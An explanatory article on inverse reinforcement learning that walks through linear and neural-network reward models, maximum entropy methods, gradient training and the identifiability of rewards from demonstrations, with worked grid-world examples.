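# Can a Neural Network Recover a Non-Linear Reward Function from Demonstrations?

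## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and when is a linear reward too simple?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from examples of an agent's behaviour, what reward it appears to pursue. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes down a reward and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Roboticists use IRL to teach machines tasks that are easier to show than to specify, and cognitive scientists use it to model why people choose as they do. Most early methods took the reward to be a weighted sum of a few measured properties of the situation. Since 2015 researchers have also used neural networks in place of the sum, hoping to learn rewards that depend on combinations of those properties.

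### A grid of four cells

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function that assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every action in every state. A reward that arrives one step later is worth γ times as much. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

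As an example, consider an agent in a two-by-two grid, with cell A at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left and D at the bottom right. At each step the agent moves to an adjacent cell or stays put, and its moves always succeed. It receives a reward of 1 for every step spent in D, −1 for every step in C, which is muddy, and 0 in A or B. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a path is the discounted sum of the rewards along it, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. An agent that stays in D forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From B, one step away, the value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. There are two short routes from A to D. The one through B is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the one through the mud is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. So the optimal policy from A is to go right, then down,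 then stay.

| Cell | Reward per step | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | right | 8.1 |
| B | 0 | down | 9 |
| C | −1 | right | 8 |
| D | 1 | stay | 10 |

Each value in the table equals the cell's reward plus γ times the best value the agent can reach next. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and most methods for solving an MDP amount to applying it repeatedly until the values stop changing.

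An observer knows the layout and the discount factor but can't see the reward column, and watches a demonstrator (many papers write "expert") go from A to B to D and stay there. In the standard IRL problem, the observer has an MDP with the reward missing and a set of demonstrations, each a sequence of states and actions, and must supply the reward. In this case the observer can infer that the reward at C is no higher than at B, since both cells lead to D in one step, but not how large any difference is.

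### Why anyone wants the reward

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave procedures for solving it. Ng and Russell had in mind scientists who want to know what reward an animal or a person is optimising, and engineers who want a machine to learn a skill by watching someone who has it.

Their starting point was a demonstrator who acts optimally and whose whole policy the observer knows. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, Pₐ the table for an agent that takes action a everywhere, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The Gradient's *Learning from Humans* (2018) sets out their central result: the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

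(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is simply the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. So the inequality requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. It is linear in R, which means that a standard linear program can search for a solution. Unfortunately R = 0 is always a solution, because every policy is optimal for an agent that never gets anything. Ng and Russell therefore added preferences of their own, for rewards that separate the demonstrated policy from its rivals by a wide margin and for rewards that are small.

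Recovering the reward, rather than just copying the behaviour, lets an agent plan again when its environment changes. Suppose someone walls off cell B. An agent with a copied policy still follows the rule "in A, go right", so it pushes against the wall forever for a return of 0. An agent that has the reward can instead go through the mud in C for a return of 7.2. However, the demonstration doesn't show how bad the mud is. The path A, B, D is the same whether the penalty for a step in C is 1 or 10, but if the penalty were more than 9, staying in A would be better.

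Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to argue for learning the reward. Repeating a demonstrated path is useless there because the traffic differs each time, and writing the reward by hand is hard because a competent driver can't say how much following distance is worth relative to a lane change. They wrote that the field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They had some evidence that it is succinct. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, their method came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a method that copied the demonstrator's action wherever it had seen one. However, the true reward depended only on which of 64 square regions the agent was in, and their method received exactly those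 64 regions as its inputs.

### Features and weighted sums

A feature is a measured property of a state from which one computes its reward. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator there were fifteen, which recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. If f(s) is the list of feature values in state s and θ a list of weights, the linear reward is

r(s) = θ·f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

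The weights are easy to interpret. The method gave collisions a weight of −0.0767 after one of the authors had driven considerately for two minutes, and +0.2340 after two minutes in which the driver hit as many cars as possible.

Linearity also simplifies the mathematics. Let μ(π) list the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The policy's expected return is then θ·μ(π), so two policies with the same μ have the same expected return under every linear reward. A learner can therefore imitate a demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's feature totals. If the weight vector has length at most 1, the difference in their expected returns is at most the distance between their lists of totals. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm gets within any chosen distance of the demonstrator's totals in a bounded number of rounds. They acknowledged that it may do so without finding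 the right θ, so good imitation is poor evidence that a method has found the reward.

Linear rewards are still used. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a linear reward and calls the assumption standard. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends the assumption by arguing that linear rewards are easier to interpret and compute with. It also repeats Ng and Russell's argument that any non-linearity can go into the features.

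That argument is correct. With one feature per cell ("is this cell C?"), every reward on the four-cell grid is linear, and Abbeel and Ng make the same remark about one feature per pair of state and action. But the weight on cell C can't be used to predict the reward for mud in another grid. For a reward that carries over, the designer needs features that mean the same thing in other grids and whose weighted sum equals the reward, and finding them may be most of the work. Whether a reward is linear depends on which features are used to describe it.

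### Non-linear rewards before neural networks

Abbeel and Ng left rewards that are non-linear in the features as an open problem, and two kinds of answer came before neural networks.

One approach was to build better features automatically. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) joined yes-or-no features into logical conjunctions ("this and that and not the other") and learned a reward from those. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) built the conjunctions with a probabilistic model that also infers how many to use. In one of their test rewards, p means "close to an object of the first colour" and q means "close to an object of the second". The reward is 1 when both hold, −2 when only p holds, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of p and q gives this reward, because q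 adds 3 when p holds and nothing when it doesn't. With the conjunctions "p and q" and "p and not q" as features, the reward becomes linear, with weights 1 and −2.

The other answer is to drop the weighted sum. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) learned reward values at a chosen set of points in feature space and interpolated between them. A kernel function controls the interpolation. For two states with feature lists x and y, its value is β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²). The more similar the lists are, the larger this value is and the more closely the two states' rewards must agree. The method also learns the λs, so the λ for a feature that makes no difference can shrink toward zero. Training is slow when there are many points, because each step inverts a matrix and the time for that grows with the cube of the number of points.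 The kernel also builds in the assumption that similar features mean similar rewards.

### The four-of-nine reward

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) was an early use of a neural network as the reward function. It introduced a reward that is difficult for all of these methods. Each cell of a grid is randomly coloured blue or red, and a cell's features are the colours of the nine cells in the three-by-three block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of these cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The paper gives only the signs, so we assume the values are +1 and −1.

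To measure how closely a weighted sum can approximate the reward, let xᵢ = 1 if neighbour i is blue and 0 if it is red, and let k be the number of blue cells. All 2⁹ = 512 colourings are equally likely. There are 126 colourings with k = 4 and another 126 with k = 5, so the reward averages 0 and its variance is 252/512, about 0.492.

The best linear fit is the set of weights, plus a constant, that minimises the average squared error. Since the nine cells are independent and play identical parts, they all get the same weight, and the fit is a straight line in k. The variance of k is 9/4. The covariance of the reward with k is

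(126 × 4 − 126 × 5)/512 = −126/512 ≈ −0.246.

The share of the variance that the line explains is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

(126/512)² ÷ (252/512 × 9/4) = 7/128 ≈ 5.5%.

The fitted line is (7/64)(4.5 − k), where k is the number of blue cells in the block. At k = 4, where the true reward is 1, it gives 0.055. Its highest value, 0.49, is at k = 0, where the true reward is zero, so an agent that maximised the fitted reward would head for the reddest part of the map.

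Adding products of pairs of features does not help. If all nine cells change colour, a pattern with four blue cells becomes one with five and the reward flips sign, but a term that records whether two cells match stays the same. Including all 36 pairs leaves the figure at 5.5%, and including the 84 triples raises it only to 14.8%.

The 5.5% describes a fit to the reward values themselves. An IRL method is given only behaviour, and quite different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so the number does not predict how badly an agent with a linear reward would do. However, Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees little here. When the true reward is not quite linear, their method loses at most an amount proportional to the largest error of the linear approximation. Even the linear approximation that minimises this error is off by 0.9 somewhere, only slightly better than a reward of zero everywhere,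 which is off by 1.

Conjunctions can express the rule, but only by listing cases. Wulfmeier and colleagues say this takes 2⁹ conjunctions, one for each colouring. Only 252 are needed, because the other 260 colourings have a reward of zero, but the result is still a lookup table. A Gaussian process with the kernel above tends to predict similar rewards for blocks with similar features, which doesn't fit this rule. Changing one red cell to blue in a block with four blue cells lowers the reward from 1 to −1, though eight of the nine features stay the same. Two blocks whose four blue cells lie in entirely different places have the same reward, even though they differ in eight features. Learning the λs doesn't help, because all nine cells matter equally.

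A very small neural network has no such difficulty. Its building block, the rectified linear unit, takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Write [x] for the larger of x and 0. Then four units give the reward exactly:

r = [k − 3] − 3[k − 4] + 3[k − 5] − [k − 6]

| k | [k − 3] | −3[k − 4] | 3[k − 5] | −[k − 6] | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
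| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | −6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | −9 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

Below k = 3, every unit outputs 0. Above k = 6, all four units are active and their slopes cancel (1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0), so the sum stays at zero up to k = 9. Each unit weights the nine cells equally and differs from the others only in its constant. The network has 44 parameters.

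### Six meanings of "suffices"

Those 44 numbers came from someone who already knew the rule, but a method that has only demonstrations must infer it. Saying that a neural network "suffices" for this can mean any of six things.

1. Can the network represent the reward? For the four-of-nine rule it can, as the formula shows.
2. Does training find it? The weights start out random, and the only signal for correcting them is a mismatch between the demonstrator's behaviour and the behaviour that the current reward would produce.
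3. Do the data determine it? Even unlimited demonstrations may fit many rewards, as the path A, B, D fits many prices for mud.
4. Is the assumed model of the demonstrator right? Wulfmeier and colleagues use the maximum entropy model, in which a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. People may err in other ways.
5. Has anyone verified the result? That takes a true reward to compare with, which an experimenter has in a constructed test and almost nobody has for a human driver.
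6. Does the learned reward hold in new settings, such as the grid with cell B walled off?

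## How does a neural network learn a reward from demonstrations?

Demonstrations contain no reward values, so a reward network cannot be trained by comparing its outputs with correct answers. Training instead adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mismatch between the demonstrated behaviour and the behaviour its rewards predict. This requires a model that gives the probability of every path under any reward.

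### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally, which causes two problems. In the four-cell grid, a single trip from A to D through the mud would rule out the true reward, because no optimal agent takes that route. The best path is also the same for many sizes of the mud penalty, so the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't show whether to raise or lower the penalty.

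Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes. They were modelling the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose behaviour was noisy and depended partly on things missing from the map. They began with the feature totals that Abbeel and Ng had matched. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average totals as the demonstrations, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), where ζ stands for a path. Roughly speaking, this is the most even distribution that still has the right totals, so it contains no preference that the totals don't require. When moves always succeed, it has the form

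P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

where R(ζ) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all paths. This is the maximum entropy model. Two paths with equal totals are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

Without discounting, the short route from A to D through B has a total reward of 1 and the short muddy route has a total of 0, so the demonstrator takes the muddy one about 27% of the time. With a mud penalty of 10 instead of 1, it would do so about once in 22,000 trips. So a noisy demonstrator, unlike an optimal one, reveals the size of the penalty by how often it takes the muddy route. The scale of the rewards now matters too, because larger rewards make the demonstrator more careful. Doubling every reward in the grid cuts the share of muddy trips from 27% to 12%.

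The maximum entropy model attaches the noise to whole paths rather than to single decisions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference with three equally good routes between two places. At the first junction, the driver picks either a direct road or a road that forks later. An action-by-action model, in which the driver chooses each action according to the best route that remains after it, gives the direct road 50% of the trips and each branch of the fork 25%. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. On the taxi data, the most likely path under the maximum entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the real trip, on average, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route. The gain over the action-by-action model is small, and it concerns only prediction, since nobody knows the drivers' true reward.

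### When moves can fail

If an action can lead to several states, a path depends on chance as well as choice. Ziebart and colleagues accounted for this by multiplying exp(R(ζ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path, an approximation they said holds if randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows how the approximate model can go wrong, using an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route through an intermediate state, or it can try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. The shortcut's expected return is −49.5. Without discounting, the approximate model gives the safe path a weight of e, the lucky path ½e, and the unlucky path almost none. It therefore predicts that the agent takes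 the shortcut on one trip in three and nearly always gets lucky, which no policy can achieve. The prediction is wrong because the model treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose, with a penalty of ln 2 units of reward.

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the safe path. The safe path and the lucky path both end at the goal and differ only in the intermediate state. To explain why the demonstrator never takes the lucky path, a learner with this model would have to give the intermediate state a reward it doesn't have.

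Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) later derived the formula rigorously in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Among the distributions with the right feature totals, the formula gives the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution that the transition probabilities produce by themselves. However, it still lets lucky outcomes become more frequent than any policy could make them.

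The causal version of the model avoids the problem. It maximises only the entropy of the agent's choices, each given the state in which the agent makes it, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. The resulting policy comes from three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first sum is over next states s′ and the second is over actions. These are the ordinary Bellman equations, except that the value of a state is a "soft" maximum of Q instead of the largest Q. The soft maximum is somewhat larger when several actions are good. Repeating the first two equations until the values settle is called soft value iteration.

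In the driving example, with all rewards zero, the soft value at the later fork is ln(1 + 1) = ln 2. The road to the fork has weight e^(ln 2) = 2 and the direct road has weight 1, so each of the three routes again gets a third of the trips. In the shortcut example, the causal model gives the shortcut Q = −49.5 and the safe route Q = 1, so the agent almost never takes the shortcut. The two versions give the same results whenever moves always succeed.

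### From visits to weights

Training adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible under the model. Let n(s, ζ) be the number of times path ζ visits state s. When moves always succeed, the log-probability of a path is

ln P(ζ) = Σ n(s, ζ) r(s) − ln Z

with the sum over states. Now raise the reward of one state s slightly. The first term changes at the rate n(s, ζ). For the second term,

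∂ ln Z / ∂r(s) = (1/Z) Σ n(s, ζ) exp(R(ζ)) = Σ P(ζ) n(s, ζ)

where both sums are over all paths. The right-hand side is the expected number of visits to s under the current reward, which we can call m(s). If d(s) is the average number of visits in the demonstrations and L is their average log-probability, then

∂L / ∂r(s) = d(s) − m(s).

So the derivative is the demonstrated visitation frequency minus the expected one. A state's reward should go up if the demonstrator visits it more often than the current reward predicts, and down if the demonstrator visits it less often. Gleave and Toyer derive the same result for the causal model, with later visits discounted in both frequencies. Their derivation assumes that the outcomes in the demonstrations occur as often as the transition probabilities imply, which is only approximately true of a finite set of demonstrations.

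In a network, the rewards depend on weights θ, and the chain rule gives

∂L / ∂θ = Σ (d(s) − m(s)) ∂r(s)/∂θ.

The first factor comes from the task and the second from the network. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, computes the second by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. Wulfmeier and colleagues built their method on this separation, so a programmer can swap one network for another without changing the part that deals with paths.

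A linear reward is the special case of a network with a single linear output and no constant. Then r(s) = θ·f(s), so ∂r(s)/∂θ is f(s), and the gradient is the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected ones. It is zero when the totals match, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition. Ziebart and colleagues note that, for a linear reward in a task where moves always succeed, the likelihood has no local peaks where training can get stuck. With hidden layers, this is no longer guaranteed, and the original reason for the exponential formula no longer applies because there is no fixed list of features whose totals must match. Gleave and Toyer say that the non-linear version still seems to work well in practice, but its only justification is that it maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations.

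### One update by hand

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between three end states (left, middle and right), which all start with a reward of 0. Of ten demonstrations, seven end on the left, two in the middle and one on the right. Because the rewards are equal, the model predicts that a third of the paths will end in each state. The error signal for the left state is therefore 0.7 − 0.333 = +0.367.

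| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated frequency | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected frequency at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Error signal | +0.367 | −0.133 | −0.233 |
| Reward after a step of size 1 | 0.367 | −0.133 | −0.233 |
| Expected frequency after that step | 0.464 | 0.281 | 0.255 |
| New error signal | +0.236 | −0.081 | −0.155 |
| Reward at convergence | 1.066 | −0.187 | −0.880 |

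The table treats each reward as a separate parameter. The errors shrink with each step and reach zero when the expected frequencies equal the demonstrated ones. At that point exp(r) on the left must be 3.5 times its value in the middle and 7 times its value on the right, so the left reward exceeds the middle one by ln 3.5 = 1.25 and the right one by ln 7 = 1.95. The demonstrations determine only these gaps, because adding 100 to all three rewards multiplies every exp(r) and Z by the same number and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rewards in the last row average zero only because they started at zero and the errors always sum to zero.

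In a network the states share weights. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 1 for the left and right states and 0 for the middle one, and a weight w connects it to the reward. The gradient for w is the sum of the errors at the two states where the unit is active, 0.367 − 0.233 = +0.133. Increasing w also raises the reward of the right state, which the demonstrator rarely visits, so other weights have to offset that increase. For a weight that connects an input feature to the hidden unit, backpropagation also multiplies each error by w and by the feature's value.

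Sharing also lets a network assign rewards to states that nobody visits. If d(s) and m(s) are both close to zero, the state produces almost no error of its own, so its reward depends on what the network has learned from states with similar features. *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation* (Wulfmeier, 2018) describes this in recordings of human driving, where only the area around the recorded paths produced any error signal.

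### The training loop

Wulfmeier and colleagues' algorithm takes as input the demonstrated visitation frequencies, the features of every state and the transition probabilities. It starts with random weights and repeats the following steps.

1. Run the features of every state through the network to get a reward for each state.
2. Solve the task for those rewards by soft value iteration. All values start at −∞ except at the goal, which stays at 0. The values then spread outward from the goal, and the iteration stops when no value changes by more than a small tolerance.
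3. Find the expected visits. Put a probability of 1 on the start state and move it forward one step at a time, according to the policy and the transition probabilities, removing whatever reaches the goal. The sum over all steps is m(s).
4. Subtract m(s) from d(s) to get the error signal for every state.
5. Backpropagate the errors and change each weight a little in the direction that increases the likelihood.

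The paper's value iteration averages V over the possible next states, as the causal version does, even though the paper states the model in terms of whole paths. The older model would instead average exp(V) and then take the logarithm, which gives too much weight to the lucky outcome of a shortcut.

The update in step 5 also includes weight decay. Wulfmeier and colleagues add the log of a prior probability of the weights to the log-likelihood, which usually means subtracting a multiple of the sum of squared weights. Each update then pulls the weights toward zero as well as toward a better fit. If no demonstration in the three-state example had ended on the right, the likelihood would keep rising as the reward there fell toward −∞, and training would never converge. The penalty prevents this but introduces some bias. With the original counts of 7, 2 and 1, subtracting 0.05 times the sum of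 squared rewards shrinks the gaps from 1.25 and 1.95 to 1.02 and 1.37. The penalty also fixes the arbitrary constant, because rewards centred on zero have the smallest sum of squares. In a network, the penalty applies to the weights rather than the rewards, so its effect on the gaps is harder to predict.

The algorithm lists a discount factor among its inputs, but the value iteration as printed doesn't use it. Without discounting, the sum over paths can be infinite, because an agent may take any number of steps before it reaches the goal. If two neighbouring cells have the same reward r, and the agent can stay or cross over at each step, there are 2ⁿ ways to spend n steps there. Each has a weight of e^(nr), so the sum is finite only if r is below −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. The four-of-nine reward has cells worth +1 in which an agent may stay indefinitely, so an implementation needs either a discount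 factor or a limit on path length.

### What the method needs and what it costs

The algorithm needs the transition probabilities as input. In the code that accompanies Alger's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the training function for the deep version requires a table with one entry for every combination of state, action and next state. For a 32 by 32 grid with five actions, that is 1,024 × 5 × 1,024, or about 5.2 million entries. Most are zero and a program can skip them, but someone still has to supply the rest. Wulfmeier wrote the transition model by hand in his driving work, and notes that it can also be learned from paths sampled on the real machine.

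The learning algorithm must also solve the whole task again at every update, since changing the network's weights changes the rewards and therefore the policy. Listing every path is infeasible because crossing the 32 by 32 grid from corner to corner takes at least 62 moves, and five choices at each move make about 2 × 10⁴³ sequences. Soft value iteration instead sweeps repeatedly over 5,120 pairs of state and action, which a computer does quickly. Demonstrations with different goals add to the work, since each goal needs its own value iteration. This approach also requires few enough states to visit them all. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so later methods estimate the expected visits from sampled paths.

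The accuracy of the error signal depends on how accurately the expected visits are computed. Snoswell and colleagues found that the procedures published by Ziebart and colleagues only approximate these visits, and that most public code had copied the approximation. Ziebart and colleagues confirmed to them that the procedures were approximate. To compute the visits exactly, Snoswell and colleagues multiply, for each time step, the total weight of all partial paths that lead into a transition by the total weight of all those that continue from it. In their experiments, which used linear rewards, exact visits led to better rewards than approximate ones. A poor result from a reward network may therefore come from approximate visits rather than from the network itself.

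The network takes a lot of computation to train but little to use. The time it takes to compute a reward doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas a Gaussian process has to compare each new state with its stored points.

### What the shape of the network adds

Wulfmeier and colleagues used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position on a map. A filter of width one covers a single cell, so a cell's reward depends only on its own features, and two cells with the same features must get the same reward. The features must therefore already include any information about the surroundings, as they do in the four-of-nine task.

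A three-by-three filter covers a cell and its neighbours, so the input can be the raw map, with one colour per cell. Each unit in the four-unit formula for the four-of-nine reward becomes a three-by-three filter, and a width-one layer combines the four results. Training has to find the weights in that formula, or others that give the same reward, from the errors in visits. Because the same filters apply everywhere, training on an error in one corner of the map changes the reward of every cell with a similar neighbourhood.

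To learn from raw maps, Wulfmeier and colleagues used a five-layer network with three-by-three filters in the first two layers and one-by-one filters in the rest. They report that this version needs more demonstrations because it has more weights to learn and the relevant surroundings are not specified in advance.

The filters also limit how much of the grid the network can use to predict each cell's reward. Two layers of three-by-three filters cover a five-by-five block, which reaches two cells in each direction. That is enough for the four-of-nine rule. But Wulfmeier and colleagues used the same design on Objectworld, a benchmark with coloured objects scattered over a grid. The reward there depends on whether an object of one colour lies within a distance of 3. An object three cells away in a straight line is outside the block, so the network can't express that rule exactly, however many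 demonstrations it gets.

The driving maps had cells 25 centimetres wide, and an obstacle affects where people drive well beyond its own cell, so Wulfmeier's network needed a much wider view. More layers would have widened the view but added weights, so he tried max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. Pooling widens the view without adding weights, but it loses the exact positions of objects. His third design ran two branches side by side, one with pooling and one without, so the reward could depend on both what is nearby and exactly where it is.

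## How much of a reward can demonstrations determine?

Suppose an observer has unlimited demonstrations, the right model of the demonstrator, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. If the demonstrator keeps returning to every state, the observer can work out its policy by counting, because the share of visits to a state in which the demonstrator takes a given action converges to that action's probability. With data and training problems set aside, the remaining question is whether the policy determines the reward, which is called identifiability. The answer depends on how the demonstrator chooses its actions and on what the observer may assume about the reward.

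### What an optimal demonstrator leaves open

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why an optimal policy is never enough to identify a single reward. A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best actions unchanged. Two non-constant rewards can also make the same policy optimal even if neither is a positive multiple of the other.

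The mud penalty in the four-cell grid illustrates the last problem. Even the complete optimal policy, which includes the best action in C, is the same for a penalty of 1 as for one of 10. A stranger solution, a reward of 1 for doing whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else, fits any optimal policy.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the rewards that share a set of optimal actions. Such a reward can be constructed by choosing any number ψ(s) as the value of each state s. For each optimal action, the reward plus γ times the expected ψ of the next state must equal ψ(s). For every other action, that sum must be less than ψ(s), by any amount. Every reward with the same optimal actions can be constructed this way. Because the shortfalls can be any size, the optimal actions don't determine how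 large the penalty for mud is.

That freedom changes how the reward ranks suboptimal policies. For an agent in A, going through the mud is better than staying put if the penalty is 1, but not if it is 10. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal actions always leave some ambiguity of this kind, except in a task with one state and two actions.

### What action probabilities add

A soft-optimal demonstrator follows the causal maximum entropy model, in which π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms gives

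ln π(a | s) − ln π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

If the demonstrator takes one action e times as often as another, the first is worth 1 more. So the observer learns how much better one action is than another, not just which action is best. This assumes the observer knows how noisy the demonstrator is. Otherwise, a careless demonstrator with large rewards looks the same as a careful one with small rewards, and the observer can't determine the scale of the reward.

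But Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows, and the policy doesn't show how much comes from each. In the four-cell grid, the agent has three actions in each cell, so a reward that depends on the state and the action consists of 12 numbers. The probabilities in each cell sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 8 independent numbers. That leaves four unknowns, one for each cell.

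Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that these unknowns are the values of the states. Rearranging the equations for the policy gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

with the sum over next states. The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the states can take its place, and that each choice produces exactly one reward, for which π is the soft-optimal policy and the chosen function is the soft value.

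The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward of each action the logarithm of its probability. An agent with this reward has no reason to plan, since all states are worth the same to it, but it behaves exactly like an agent heading for D.

### Potential shaping

Replacing V with V − Φ in the formula, where Φ is a function of the states, adds γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. This is the average over next states of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the term that potential shaping adds to the reward of each transition.

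The proof that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged takes a few lines. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms have a discounted total of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term shrinks to zero as the path continues, or is exactly zero if the path ends in a state where Φ = 0. So shaping changes every return from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The differences in value between actions stay the same, and so do the optimal policy and the soft-optimal probabilities.

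An agent moves along a line of states 0, 1, 2 and 3, with γ = 0.9. At each step it can stay or move to an adjacent state. It gets a reward of 1 for entering state 3, where the task ends, and 0 otherwise. If Φ = (0, 5, −5, 0), the shaped reward for moving from 1 to 2 is 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = −9.5.

| State | Move back | Stay | Move forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | −5 | −0.5 | −9.5 |
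| 2 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

The return for going straight from 0 to 3 is

4.5 + 0.9 × (−9.5) + 0.81 × 6 = 0.81,

the same as under the true reward, because Φ(0) = 0. From state 1 the return changes from 0.9 to −4.1, a drop of Φ(1) = 5. Going back looks cheaper than going forward in state 1, at −5 against −9.5. But an agent that goes back and then heads for the end gets −5 + 0.9 × 0.81 = −4.271, which is worse than −4.1, so it still goes forward.

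### Averages and unvisited states

Cao and colleagues' reward depends on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate also let it depend on the next state, which adds another kind of ambiguity. Suppose an agent that tries to move forward from state 2 slips half the time and stays where it is. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping averages 0.5, as does a reward of 11 for arriving and −10 for slipping. The demonstrator chooses before it knows which will happen, so it behaves the same under both rewards. Rewards for transitions that never occur can take any value without affecting its behaviour. Skalse and Abate call both kinds of change to the reward S′-redistribution. They prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

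They also prove that all the rewards in this set rank every policy in the same order, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Any two of these rewards would therefore be zero distance apart under a measure that ignores shaping and the other harmless changes. This result is much better than the one for an optimal demonstrator.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theory to tasks with continuous states and actions and a fixed number of steps. It shows that the distribution of paths determines the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in places the demonstrator never visits. A soft-optimal demonstrator gives every action some probability, so with unlimited data the only unvisited places are those that no policy could reach, which are the same for every reward.

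Real datasets leave much more of the reward undetermined. If the penalty for mud is 10, a soft-optimal demonstrator would probably never take the short muddy route in a thousand trips. An observer could infer that the mud is bad, but would have little evidence of how bad it is.

### Conditions that narrow the ambiguity

If the reward depends on the state alone, a soft-optimal demonstrator can reveal all of it except a constant. Suppose action a leads from s to s₁ and action b leads from s to s₂. The agent gets r(s) either way, so it cancels:

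ln π(a | s) − ln π(b | s) = γ(V(s₁) − V(s₂)).

The observer can therefore calculate the difference in value between any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues call two such states linked, and use the same term for any two states connected by a chain of such pairs. They prove that when moves always succeed, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. The same condition applies when moves can fail, provided each state also has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. Adversarial IRL, a method for larger tasks, relies on a similar result for state-only rewards, whose conditions Cao and colleagues make precise.

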